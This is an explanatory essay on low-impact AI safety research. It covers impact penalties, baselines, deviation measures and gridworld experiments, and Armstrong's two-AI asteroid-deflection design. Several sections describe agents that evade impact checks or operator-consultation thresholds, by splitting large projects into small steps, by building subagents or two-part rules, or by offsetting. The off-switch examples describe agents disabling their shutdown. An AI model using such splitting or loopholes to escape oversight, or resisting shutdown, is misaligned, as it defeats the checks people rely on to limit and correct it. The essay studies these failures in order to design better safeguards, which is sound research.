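# Reaching high-impact goals through sequences of low-impact steps

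## How an impact check works, one step at a time or in total

A low-impact AI is designed to do its task while leaving the rest of the world mostly unchanged. The idea comes from AI safety research, where most work on it concerns agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to score well on a goal. The usual method is an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. A cruder method is a check that each action must pass before the agent can take it. Both methods have trouble with large changes made in small steps, because twenty small actions can add up to a change that no check would have allowed as a single action. Splitting means dividing a large change into steps small enough for each to pass, whether or not the aim is to get past the check.

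The argument for limiting an AI's impact starts from the fact that a simple goal can be met in many ways, some of them drastic. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers three goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing a person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these in ordinary ways, such as improving production or sorting messages. A very powerful one could also seize the Earth's resources for paperclip factories, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient along with the tumour. The interview podcast AXRP (2021) gives taking control of the power supply or of the world's computers as further examples of drastic means.

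Nobody can write every missing condition (such as "and don't kill anyone") into the goal in advance, because the list has to grow as the system gains new ways to affect people. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by dividing an agent's reward into two parts. The first covers the task and is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The second has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A general penalty on change is a rough substitute for the second part, and a reasonable one to the extent that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

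Another hope is that "have fewer side effects" is simpler to teach than a list of harms. *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment concepts, gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. Self-replicating machines that kept multiplying after the last car was painted would be an unnecessarily large side effect, and a rule against large side effects would penalize them even if nobody had thought to forbid them. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to state this rule compactly.

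### The penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $U$ is the quantity the agent maximises. $u$ scores how well the agent does the task, for example by how much spam it has caught. $R$ is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact, and $\mu$ is a positive number that sets how much impact matters relative to the task.

They add that $u$ should have a ceiling, and that getting close to it should not be too hard. Without a ceiling, more reward could always make up for more impact. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mu$ is 0.1. Any plan with $R$ above 10 then scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, however well it does the task. A penalty of this kind therefore implicitly caps impact.

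Choosing $\mu$ is difficult. The cautious procedure is to start with $\mu$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist. A designer could lower $\mu$ a million times with no result, and the next reduction could lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

In their version, $R$ compares two whole worlds, one with the AI switched on and one without it. Later proposals penalize the agent as it acts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every time step. They treat the penalty's baseline and deviation measure as two separate choices, which earlier work had combined.

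### What to compare, and how to measure the difference

The baseline is the state of the world against which the check measures the agent's impact. The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This baseline works badly when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

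The initial inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start, and in that world the customer has eaten the sushi too. (Armstrong and Levinstein use a close relative, the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The two can differ a little, since the mere presence of an idle machine may affect people.)

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action and done nothing instead. The baseline already includes the effects of earlier actions, so each change incurs a penalty only once, when it happens. This removes the incentive to undo finished work but causes problems in other situations.

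A comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. An agent that lights a long fuse has changed almost nothing one second later. An inaction rollout fixes this by forecasting what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The check compares a forecast from the actual state with one from the baseline, so the explosion counts against the action that lit the fuse.

The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. Counting every physical difference doesn't work, because every action moves atoms and the disturbance spreads. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that finds its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth. Over a billion years the planets will drift from their former orbits, and killing every human being would be a trivial impact compared with displacing that much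 mass. A usable measure therefore has to pick out the differences that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, hoping that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Other measures look at what the agent could still do afterwards. The unreachability measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it hits its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability repairs this by averaging, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach. Attainable utility replaces states with goals. It is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from where it now stands, and the measure averages the change over a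 set of $n$ goals:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| V_i(s') - V_i(s) \right|$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$ in the actual state $s$, and $s'$ is the baseline state. Take three goals that stand at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the baseline, and at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 after the agent's action. The changes are a loss of 0.2, nothing, and a gain of 0.4, so $d$ is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. The vertical bars make gains in ability cost as much as losses. Relative reachability, in its standard form, counts only losses, and an agent that grows more powerful pays nothing under it for the growth.

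### Twenty steps of half a unit

The remaining choice is whether to judge each step alone or all steps together. A step check passes or refuses each action without regard to earlier ones. A running total is the combined impact of all steps so far, which is compared with a budget. The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses a running total, adding up the penalties of every action in a plan.

An agent could carry out a project with a total impact of 10 units on the deviation measure in 20 steps of 0.5 each. A step check with a limit of 1 would allow every step, so the agent would finish the project. A running total with a budget of 5 would allow the first ten steps but stop the project at the eleventh, which would bring the total to 5.5. Both checks would refuse the whole project if the agent tried it as a single action.

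The measured impact also depends on the baseline. At step 15, the stepwise inaction baseline already includes the first fourteen steps, so the measured impact is 0.5. Against the initial inaction baseline, it is 7.5. With the initial baseline, a limit of 1 would stop the project at its third step, even though each check measures impact at a single moment and doesn't add up the results of earlier checks.

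A running total and the distance from the initial inaction baseline agree only while every step pushes the world in the same direction. In a second project, whose first ten steps change the world and whose last ten change it back, the running total keeps growing during the last ten steps while the distance shrinks.

| Step | Impact of that step alone | Running total, either project | Distance from initial inaction, first project | Distance from initial inaction, second project |
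|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The budget of 5 stops the second project at step 11, just as the agent starts to tidy up. A check on distance lets the agent finish. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty from the 2022 paper *All's well that ends well* that falls between these two checks. It penalizes each step for any increase in distance from the baseline and gives credit for any decrease, with a discount for time. When these amounts are added up, the intermediate distances cancel and only the distance at the end is left.

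The example's arithmetic assumes that impacts add, but often they don't. The first nineteen spans of a twenty-span bridge do little to change who can cross a river, but the last one changes it a great deal. The unreachability measure fails to add in another way. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that smashes ten vases one at a time gets a penalty of 1 for each, while an agent that smashes all ten in one blow gets a penalty of 1 in total, so splitting the action raises the total penalty.

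Splitting a course of action into steps does not reduce a plain penalty if the impacts add. Twenty penalties of $0.5\mu$ come to $10\mu$, the same as one penalty for the whole. Granularity, meaning how finely a course of action is divided into the steps that are checked, matters so much because of the fixed limit on single steps. Fixed limits have another drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an omelette. An agent that is absolutely forbidden to make its starting state unreachable can never break an egg, whatever the reward, while an agent under a penalty can break one if the reward is large enough to outweigh the damage.

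In the example, both checks treat worthwhile and harmful projects alike. The step check lets through any project of twenty half-unit steps, whether it builds a hospital or a weapon, and the budget stops either one at step 11. To allow the hospital and stop the weapon, a check needs some information besides size.

### Measurement, approval and intent

A person's approval is one source of such information. The overseer, meaning the person or system that approves or scores an agent's steps, can approve a large change because it is good and reject a small one because it is bad. An impact measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones unless somebody builds that in. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI picks the reaction with the least waste for its output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction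 would have released a larger amount of something harmless. An engineer who knew what was in the waste could tell the two apart. But a person can be tired or deceived, and may not remember the first fourteen steps when asked to approve the fifteenth.

The two kinds of check can also work together. Both Arbital and Lindner and colleagues suggest that high measured impact should prompt the system to consult its operators, rather than only penalize the agent. This takes less of the overseer's attention, but it has the same weakness as the step check. If only steps above 1 trigger a question, the operators are never asked about the twenty-step project, because none of its steps exceeds 1.

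If a forbidden plan would score well, an agent has an incentive to find a similar plan that the impact measure doesn't count, and splitting the plan into smaller steps is about the simplest way to do that. But a large impact can also build up without anyone intending it. Armstrong and Levinstein list a known problem with their approach, in which a series of low-impact AIs make decisions that together have a large impact, although no single AI does. Arbital credits Armstrong with a related case in which two AIs share a task and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each AI compares the world with one in which it does nothing, finds that the other would have done the work anyway, and rates its own impact as almost zero.

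The right remedy depends on whether the agent is drifting or splitting a project on purpose. If a designer lowers the limit in the example from 1 to 0.4, drift in steps of 0.5 stops, but an agent that splits on purpose can still finish the same project by cutting it into 25 steps of 0.4.

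## Two low-impact AIs aim a laser at an asteroid

An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if somebody supplies the right coordinates. An AI under a strict impact penalty won't supply them, because saving the planet is an enormous change. In April 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed splitting the job between two such AIs. One supplies the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each acts as if the other were switched off. One coordinate alone achieves nothing, so each AI can supply its own at almost no penalty, and the laser can then use both to deflect the asteroid.

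### Why not simply lower the penalty

The obvious way to get more work out of a low-impact AI is to reduce $\mu$, the weight on the impact penalty. The danger is that the agent could jump suddenly from idle to harmful. Suppose, though, that the agent can do nothing, which scores 0, follow a modest plan with a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 3, or follow a drastic plan with a task score of 1 and an impact of 8. As $\mu$ falls, the agent switches from doing nothing to the modest plan at about 0.167, then to the drastic plan at 0.1, so the designer has a usable range between those two values.

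Now suppose that any visible action adds 3 units of impact, because people notice that an AI has done something. The impacts become 6 and 11. The modest plan now beats doing nothing only when $\mu$ is below 0.083, but the drastic plan already does so at 0.09. No value of $\mu$ produces the modest plan, so a designer who lowers $\mu$ gradually will see nothing happen for a long time and then get the drastic plan.

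Armstrong and Levinstein regard this extra impact from being noticed as the central difficulty. News that the AI had done anything at all might spread and affect economic policy or the future development of AI, so for some tasks there may be no safe value of $\mu$. Naiff and Goel add that designers might not realise they had moved $\mu$ outside the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. In 2023 they still considered the problem open, even for a designer who has a correct measure of impact.

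Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to permit one particular large effect. They think this is feasible because people can describe the good they want far more clearly than all the harms they fear. One option is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty, so that the AI can send useful advice but is still penalized for any other influence on the world. But the advice itself may be dangerous, and the penalty no longer covers it. The asteroid design instead keeps the message under the penalty and exempts the situation in which both AIs are on.

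### How each coordinate counts as low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein call the AIs Alice, which supplies the x-coordinate, and Bob, which supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's goal applies only to worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, Alice should output the correct x-coordinate and otherwise change very little. Bob's goal is the same, but for the y-coordinate and worlds in which Alice is off. This is conditional low impact, in which an AI keeps its impact small on the assumption that a stated condition holds, whether or not it does.

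Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, a random value replaces a missing one, and deflecting the asteroid counts as 100 units of impact.

| Alice | Bob | Chance that the laser hits | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| on | off | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| off | on | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| on | on | certain | 100 |

Alice assumes that Bob is off. Supplying the correct x then raises the expected impact from 0.0001 to 0.1, because the laser will almost certainly miss without a correct y. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and a correct x is worth 1 point, Alice gains 1 point and loses about 0.01, so it supplies x. Bob makes the same calculation about y. In reality both are on, so the laser receives both coordinates and the asteroid misses the Earth. If Alice had taken Bob's presence into account, supplying the correct x would have raised the expected impact from 0.1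 to 100. The penalty of about 10 points would have outweighed the 1 point gained, so Alice would not have supplied x.

Other kinds of damage still incur the full penalty. If Alice escaped onto the internet or hid something harmful in the coordinates, the world would be very different even with Bob off. The penalty exempts only effects that require both AIs to be on.

The design doesn't require Alice to believe anything false. Armstrong's essay *Utility vs Probability* (2015) shows that changing an agent's goal can have the same effect on its choices as changing its beliefs. Alice's expected gain from supplying the correct x instead of a wrong one is

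$$P(\text{Bob off})\,G_{\text{off}} + P(\text{Bob on})\,G_{\text{on}}$$

where each $G$ is the gain in that situation. The designer gives Alice the same fixed score in every world where Bob is on, which makes $G_{\text{on}}$ zero. Even if Alice puts the chance that Bob is off at one in a million, the remaining term decides which action scores higher. The chance only has to be above zero. Armstrong and Levinstein get this by sending an AI's switch-on signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which could in principle block it.

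If the fixed score were lower than what Alice could expect with Bob off, Alice would have an incentive to cut Bob's power. Armstrong therefore sets it so that Alice expects the same score whether Bob is on or off. A designer can't work out that number from outside, because it depends on Alice's own probability estimates.

### Where the design breaks

The design needs two AIs that can't observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that it fails for a pair of robots that move around and meet. Each robot would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and its behaviour would become undefined.

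Armstrong explores a similar problem in *The president didn't die* (2015). An AI is known to behave safely if a US president dies on a certain 1 April, and the designer wants it to behave just as safely if the president lives. One failed solution is to make the AI believe in the death whatever it sees. The AI then has to infer a conspiracy to hide the death, and the more it searches without finding one, the more powerful it must conclude the conspiracy is. Another failed solution, which Armstrong credits to Daniel Dewey, keeps the AI's beliefs accurate but changes this one to "the president died" before each decision. If the death would have led to a nuclear war, the AI could walk through an intact Paris, see an undamaged army barracks, and start digging under imaginary rubble to find out whether any of the building remains.

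Alice would be in much the same position as Dewey's AI. Once Bob's robot comes into view, Alice's score depends only on worlds in which Bob's signal failed and something that looks exactly like his robot turned up anyway, and behaviour that is good in such strange worlds may be bad in the real one.

Another flaw remains even if the AIs never meet. Alice could build a device that supplies the correct x if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The device might be a subagent, a second agent that Alice starts. Alice's penalty covers only worlds where Bob is off, and in those worlds the device is harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on.

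Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to tell two-part rules of this kind from ordinary ones, which makes such rules hard to ban. They compare the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which roughly means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. The word looks artificial to an English speaker, but in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", the definition of "green" would need a date.

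In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the two-AI arrangement achieves much. Kosoy argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If they want the AI to work out the physics itself, the goal "correct x-coordinate" may be dangerous, because the AI could exploit an unintended way of influencing the world.

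Her point about the oracle seems right for this example, since aiming at a known object is a well-defined calculation. It is weaker against the general strategy, which is meant for tasks that people can't specify so precisely. Her worry about unintended influence applies to those tasks, and the design's only defence is the impact penalty. The penalty may be enough for influence that would show up with Bob off, but it does nothing about influence that appears only when both AIs are running.

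### Armstrong's attempts at a repair

Later in April 2015, Armstrong proposed an extra condition to rule out devices that behave differently when Bob is on. A far more intelligent observer who studied Alice's output should be unable to tell that Bob made any difference. He took the idea from his essay *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015), which describes a child who must play quietly and knows that a parent will look in at midnight. A child who makes noise until 23:59 and then falls silent for two minutes reveals when the check happens, while one who is quiet all evening does not. Similarly, a robot with a special rule for Bob would reveal that Bob matters, but a robot without such a rule should be as safe with Bob on as with Bob off.

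Armstrong later added a note to the essay saying that the method doesn't seem to work as stated. His counterexample is a rule that all paperclips must contain gold. An AI could satisfy it by requiring paperclips of a certain commercial value, for which gold turns out to be the best material, or by leaving the iron unpurified so that a few gold atoms remain. Both seem valid ways to follow the rule without mentioning gold, and they lead to very different behaviour.

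His next attempt, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, limits what the robots' goals can refer to. Alice and Bob now each design a robot that moves around before physically aiming the laser. Alice may define its robot's goals only in terms of yes-or-no facts that meet two conditions:

- The fact's definition must not involve Bob. "A nuclear war starts" is acceptable, but "a nuclear war starts if and only if Bob is on" isn't.
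- Switching Bob on must not change the fact's probability by more than a factor of 100 in either direction.

Seeing Bob's robot fails the second condition because it is almost impossible when Bob is off and almost certain when Bob is on. Alice's robot therefore has no reason to change its behaviour when the two meet. An asteroid strike on Earth meets the condition because the laser in this version is imperfect, so a correct aim cuts the odds of a strike only about tenfold. If Alice can't design a robot within these limits, Alice does nothing, which Armstrong counts as a graceful failure. If the ban on two-part facts fails, the robot's behaviour is undefined, with nothing to push it towards harm or keep it from causing harm.

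The discussion beneath the essay pointed out that a factor of 100 is far too generous for something like nuclear war, since it would let the chance rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. One suggestion was to use a series of AIs that each change a probability only slightly. With a limit of 2 per AI, four of them could change the odds of an asteroid strike by a factor of 16, more than the job requires. But seven could make a war 128 times as likely, and the person who suggested this didn't see how to prevent that. Another suggestion was to keep the limit at 2 but exempt the deflection itself, which brings back the exemption that the asteroid design was meant to avoid. Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

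### The same fact as a warning

Alice and Bob deliberately have a large joint impact, which Armstrong and Levinstein list as a danger of low-impact AIs. Both the strategy and the danger are possible because limiting each AI's individual impact doesn't limit their combined impact. Alice and Bob have an impact of 0.1 each, but 100 together. The designers chose those two parts because they knew what the combined impact would be. When different people build a series of AIs for different purposes, probably nobody has checked the combined impact.

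The proposed remedy makes each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, using the method from *Utility vs Probability*. But the asteroid design relies on the same indifference, so this can't be a general remedy. Whether it helps depends on how the AIs' effects combine. The table gives Alice's measured impact in three cases, each with a joint impact of 100 units.

| How the 100 units arise | Measured impact if Alice takes the others into account | Measured impact if Alice assumes the others are off |
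|---|---|---|
| Alice or Bob could do the whole job alone | 0 | 100 |
| The job needs both Alice and Bob | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Alice is one of 200 AIs that add 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Indifference solves the problem when either AI could do everything alone, and it stops Alice from planning around what Bob will do. But it removes the protection an ordinary penalty would have given when a harmful result needs both AIs, and it makes no difference when many small effects add up.

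Armstrong and Levinstein present the remedy as a patch for one issue and say that a proof of safety would be much better. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, and that the idea may still be unsafe then.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar accumulation across whole societies. It distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the "decisive" kind, a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. As with the two coordinates, the severity of each part is a poor guide to the severity of the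 whole.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence to AI without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI that seeks power. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. As more companies follow, wages fall as a share of the economy, and people lose influence as workers and consumers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Each change makes the next one harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning every AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Making the AIs indifferent to one another wouldn't help either, since the process can continue without any of them knowing about the others.

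*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that technological progress in AI continues without interruption. This criticism seems especially relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers for much of their work, people would keep some of the influence that comes from being needed.

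## A vase, a door and a red light under the stepwise baseline

A single agent can also build up a large change, and the penalty for doing so depends largely on the baseline. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent for a change at every step while the change lasts, whereas the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes it once. Researchers moved to the stepwise baseline around 2019 because the older one can give an agent a reason to undo its own task.

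### Putting the vase back

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world to show the problem. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward of 50. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the initial inaction baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

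Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, the agent takes the vase off at step 3, and an intact vase counts as a deviation of 1. The deviation then lasts for 18 steps. If the agent puts the vase back at step 4, the deviation ends, but under the stepwise baseline, putting it back is a new change with its own penalty.

| What the agent does | Total deviation, initial inaction | Total deviation, stepwise inaction |
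|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 18 | 1 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back | 1 | 2 |

With a penalty weight of $\mu$, the initial baseline gives a score of $50 - 18\mu$ for saving the vase and $50 - \mu$ for letting it break after all. The agent prefers the broken vase at every positive value of $\mu$, so a designer can't fix the problem by adjusting the weight. Under the stepwise baseline, saving the vase scores higher.

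Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the incentive to offset. They compare offsetting to building a car and immediately taking it apart. Krakovna and colleagues, who first published their relative reachability measure in 2018, adopted a variant of the baseline in a later version of their paper.

### The gridworld experiments

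Both groups tested their designs in gridworlds, small grids where a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines (the starting state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). The agent practised for 10,000 runs, and they averaged the results over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour, and 0 meant the behaviour that the gridworld was designed to expose. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that scored best, so bad tuning probably didn't cause the failures.

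In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. It had no reason to put the vase back, so the penalty caused the offsetting. Most penalties with the initial inaction baseline produced offsetting, and several scored 0. The exceptions were mainly measures that count only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these measures did not penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well.

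The two inaction baselines performed alike in the other two worlds. In the sushi restaurant described earlier, both did well, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. In a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the score depended only on the deviation measure. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it didn't distinguish between pushing the box irreversibly into a corner and pushing it somewhere recoverable.

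Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. An agent could fail by:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The full design penalizes changes in attainable utility for 30 randomly generated goals. Most of the other agents differ from it in one feature.

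| Agent | Baseline | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | Stepwise inaction | Nowhere |
| Initial inaction variant | Initial inaction | Vase |
| Starting state variant | Starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Variant that penalizes only losses | Stepwise inaction | Off switch |
| Variant without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Off switch |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Off switch, vase |
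| No penalty | None | Crate, person, off switch |

The full design and the initial inaction variant differ only in their baseline, and their results differ only in the vase world. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, too, the stepwise and initial baselines give different results only in a vase world, and Turner and colleagues took theirs from the earlier version of that work. The experimental evidence for the stepwise baseline over the initial one therefore comes from a single kind of environment.

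Krakovna later lost confidence in that environment. She told AXRP in 2021 that in its first version, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this by changing the layout so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She had come to see the offsetting as a sign of a badly designed reward, because the agent received it for rescuing the vase, regardless of what happened to the vase afterwards.

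### A change paid for once

Penalizing a lasting change only once protects the rescued vase, but it also means that changes nobody wanted are penalized only once. The table shows the total penalty, in multiples of $\mu$, for three ways of making a lasting change of 10 units during a run of 20 steps.

| When the agent makes the change | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| All at step 1 | 200 | 10 |
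| 0.5 units at every step | 105 | 10 |
| All at step 20 | 10 | 10 |

The initial baseline penalises late changes less, because the penalty applies for fewer steps. The stepwise baseline gives the same total penalty on any schedule, provided the impacts add, so an agent can't avoid the penalty by making the change gradually. It incurs a penalty for all 10 units, but not for keeping the result in place.

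The agent avoids the whole penalty only if the designer uses the stepwise measurement to check each step against a limit. With the limit of 1 from the earlier example, every half-unit step passes, so the agent is not penalized for any of the 10 units of change.

### When the damage comes later

Penalizing damage once works only if the penalty applies while the agent is causing the damage. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent dropping a vase from a high-rise building. (Vika is Krakovna's username on LessWrong.) The vase is still whole just after the agent lets go. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it, so the broken vase is already part of the baseline.

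The off switch in Turner and colleagues' experiments shows how large the error can be. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before a shutdown. Suppose the measure contains one goal, staying switched on, which is worth 1 point per step, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each later step. If the agent disables the switch at once, its attainable utility is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the experiments' usual $\gamma$ of 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, its attainable utility is 249, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is only 1, although an agent that never disabled the switch would be shut down and have an attainable utility of 0.

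Inaction rollouts fix the problem in both examples. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase at the step in which it let go. For the off switch, one forecast ends with the agent running and the other with the agent shut down, so the difference is again the full 250.

How far ahead the rollouts count depends on the design. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later step, so an effect after that step went unmeasured. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps. For a goal $i$, the rollout value of a state $s$ is

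$$W_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_i(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$, and $V_i$ is the attainable utility of the goal. The penalty then compares rollout values instead of immediate ones.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, and a goal involving the vase is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the measured loss is about 0.95 if the vase breaks after 5 steps and less than 0.01 if it breaks after 500. The average includes very late damage in principle, but the penalty for it is almost zero unless $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1.

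### The open door and the red light

Even with a perfect forecast, a problem remains when the task requires an action that will cause damage unless the agent later acts to prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. The agent must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

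When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent receives a penalty, which stands even if it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it would save the vase, but Krakovna told AXRP that the stepwise baseline would actually penalize this, because it departs from what would now happen by default.

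The initial inaction baseline handles the door correctly. If the agent had stayed at home, the door would have remained closed and the vase whole. The agent can return to that state by closing the door, and it is penalized for the broken vase if it doesn't. Closing the door is also offsetting, but here the designer wants it, because the agent opened the door only to get to the shop.

Vika gives a more serious version in which the agent drives along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout includes the collision, so the agent receives a penalty for it. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent can drive on without a further penalty and would probably be penalized for stopping.

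Suppose that reaching B is worth 50 points, and call the weighted penalty for the collision $c$. With a deviation measure that penalizes gains and losses equally, the agent's options under the stepwise baseline are roughly:

- staying at A, which scores 0
- driving through the light, which scores $50 - c$
- stopping at the light and then continuing, which scores $50 - 2c$.

The agent hits the pedestrian if $c$ is below 50 and never sets off if $c$ is above 50. No value of $c$ makes it drive to B and stop on the way. A measure that penalizes only losses might remove the penalty for stopping, but stopping would still have no advantage over driving through, so even the smallest penalty for delay would make the agent drive through. The initial baseline gives 50 for stopping and less for hitting the pedestrian, so the agent stops at any positive $c$.

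In the comments on Krakovna's essay, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows an impact measure needs to understand what it is measuring, since a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should rank the two, because it would register more lost options for the pedestrian. She said the example illustrates a different problem, that the agent has no incentive to prevent a delayed effect it has already set up. This seems right, because the agent in the calculation above fails to stop even when $c$ is large enough to reflect the seriousness of a death.

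These objections rest on worked examples, and Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments included neither the door nor the red light. But the reasoning needs few assumptions and readers can check each step, so I doubt an experiment would change it much.

### A winding road

The stepwise baseline can also penalize harmless steps. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash at the next bend. If the agent turns the wheel, its rollout continues past the bend, while the baseline rollout ends in a crash. The agent can incur a penalty for this difference at every bend, so a drive with 200 bends could bring 200 penalties, even though the car arrives undamaged. The initial inaction baseline compares the drive with a car that never left, so it adds no separate penalty for each turn of the wheel.

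On the same road, the agent can do real damage without being penalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of spilling coffee in the car, which goes unpenalized because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. They suggest replacing "do nothing" with a better default, such as following the road. But somebody has to define this default, and it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

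Lindner and colleagues trace a related error to the rollout from the agent's actual state, which assumes that the agent will never act again. If an agent considers jumping, the forecast has it jump but not prepare for its landing. They suggest forecasting what the agent would do next instead. They also note that the initial baseline isn't always safe on the road either, because an agent that takes over from a human driver at speed will crash if it does nothing from the start.

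### Krakovna's remedies and what they cost

By 2020 Krakovna recommended returning to the initial inaction baseline and preventing harmful offsetting through the task reward. In the vase world, the designer would replace the single reward for the rescue with 1 point for every step in which the vase is intact. If an intact vase also counts as a deviation of 1, the agent gains $1 - \mu$ per step by leaving it alone, so it has no reason to put the vase back as long as $\mu$ is below 1. Krakovna and colleagues consider it fair to leave this to the task reward, since a designer should be able to say which results belong to the task.

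Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the finished task may also outweigh the task's harmful side effects. The agent would keep earning reward after finishing, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. And some tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that if an AI finds a cure for cancer, the people it saves will go on to do many things they wouldn't otherwise have done. These are all deviations from the initial baseline, and a designer can hardly list them in the reward. Krakovna agreed that these effects are hard to specify and hard to separate from side effects the agent should clean up, such as pollution from a new power plant.

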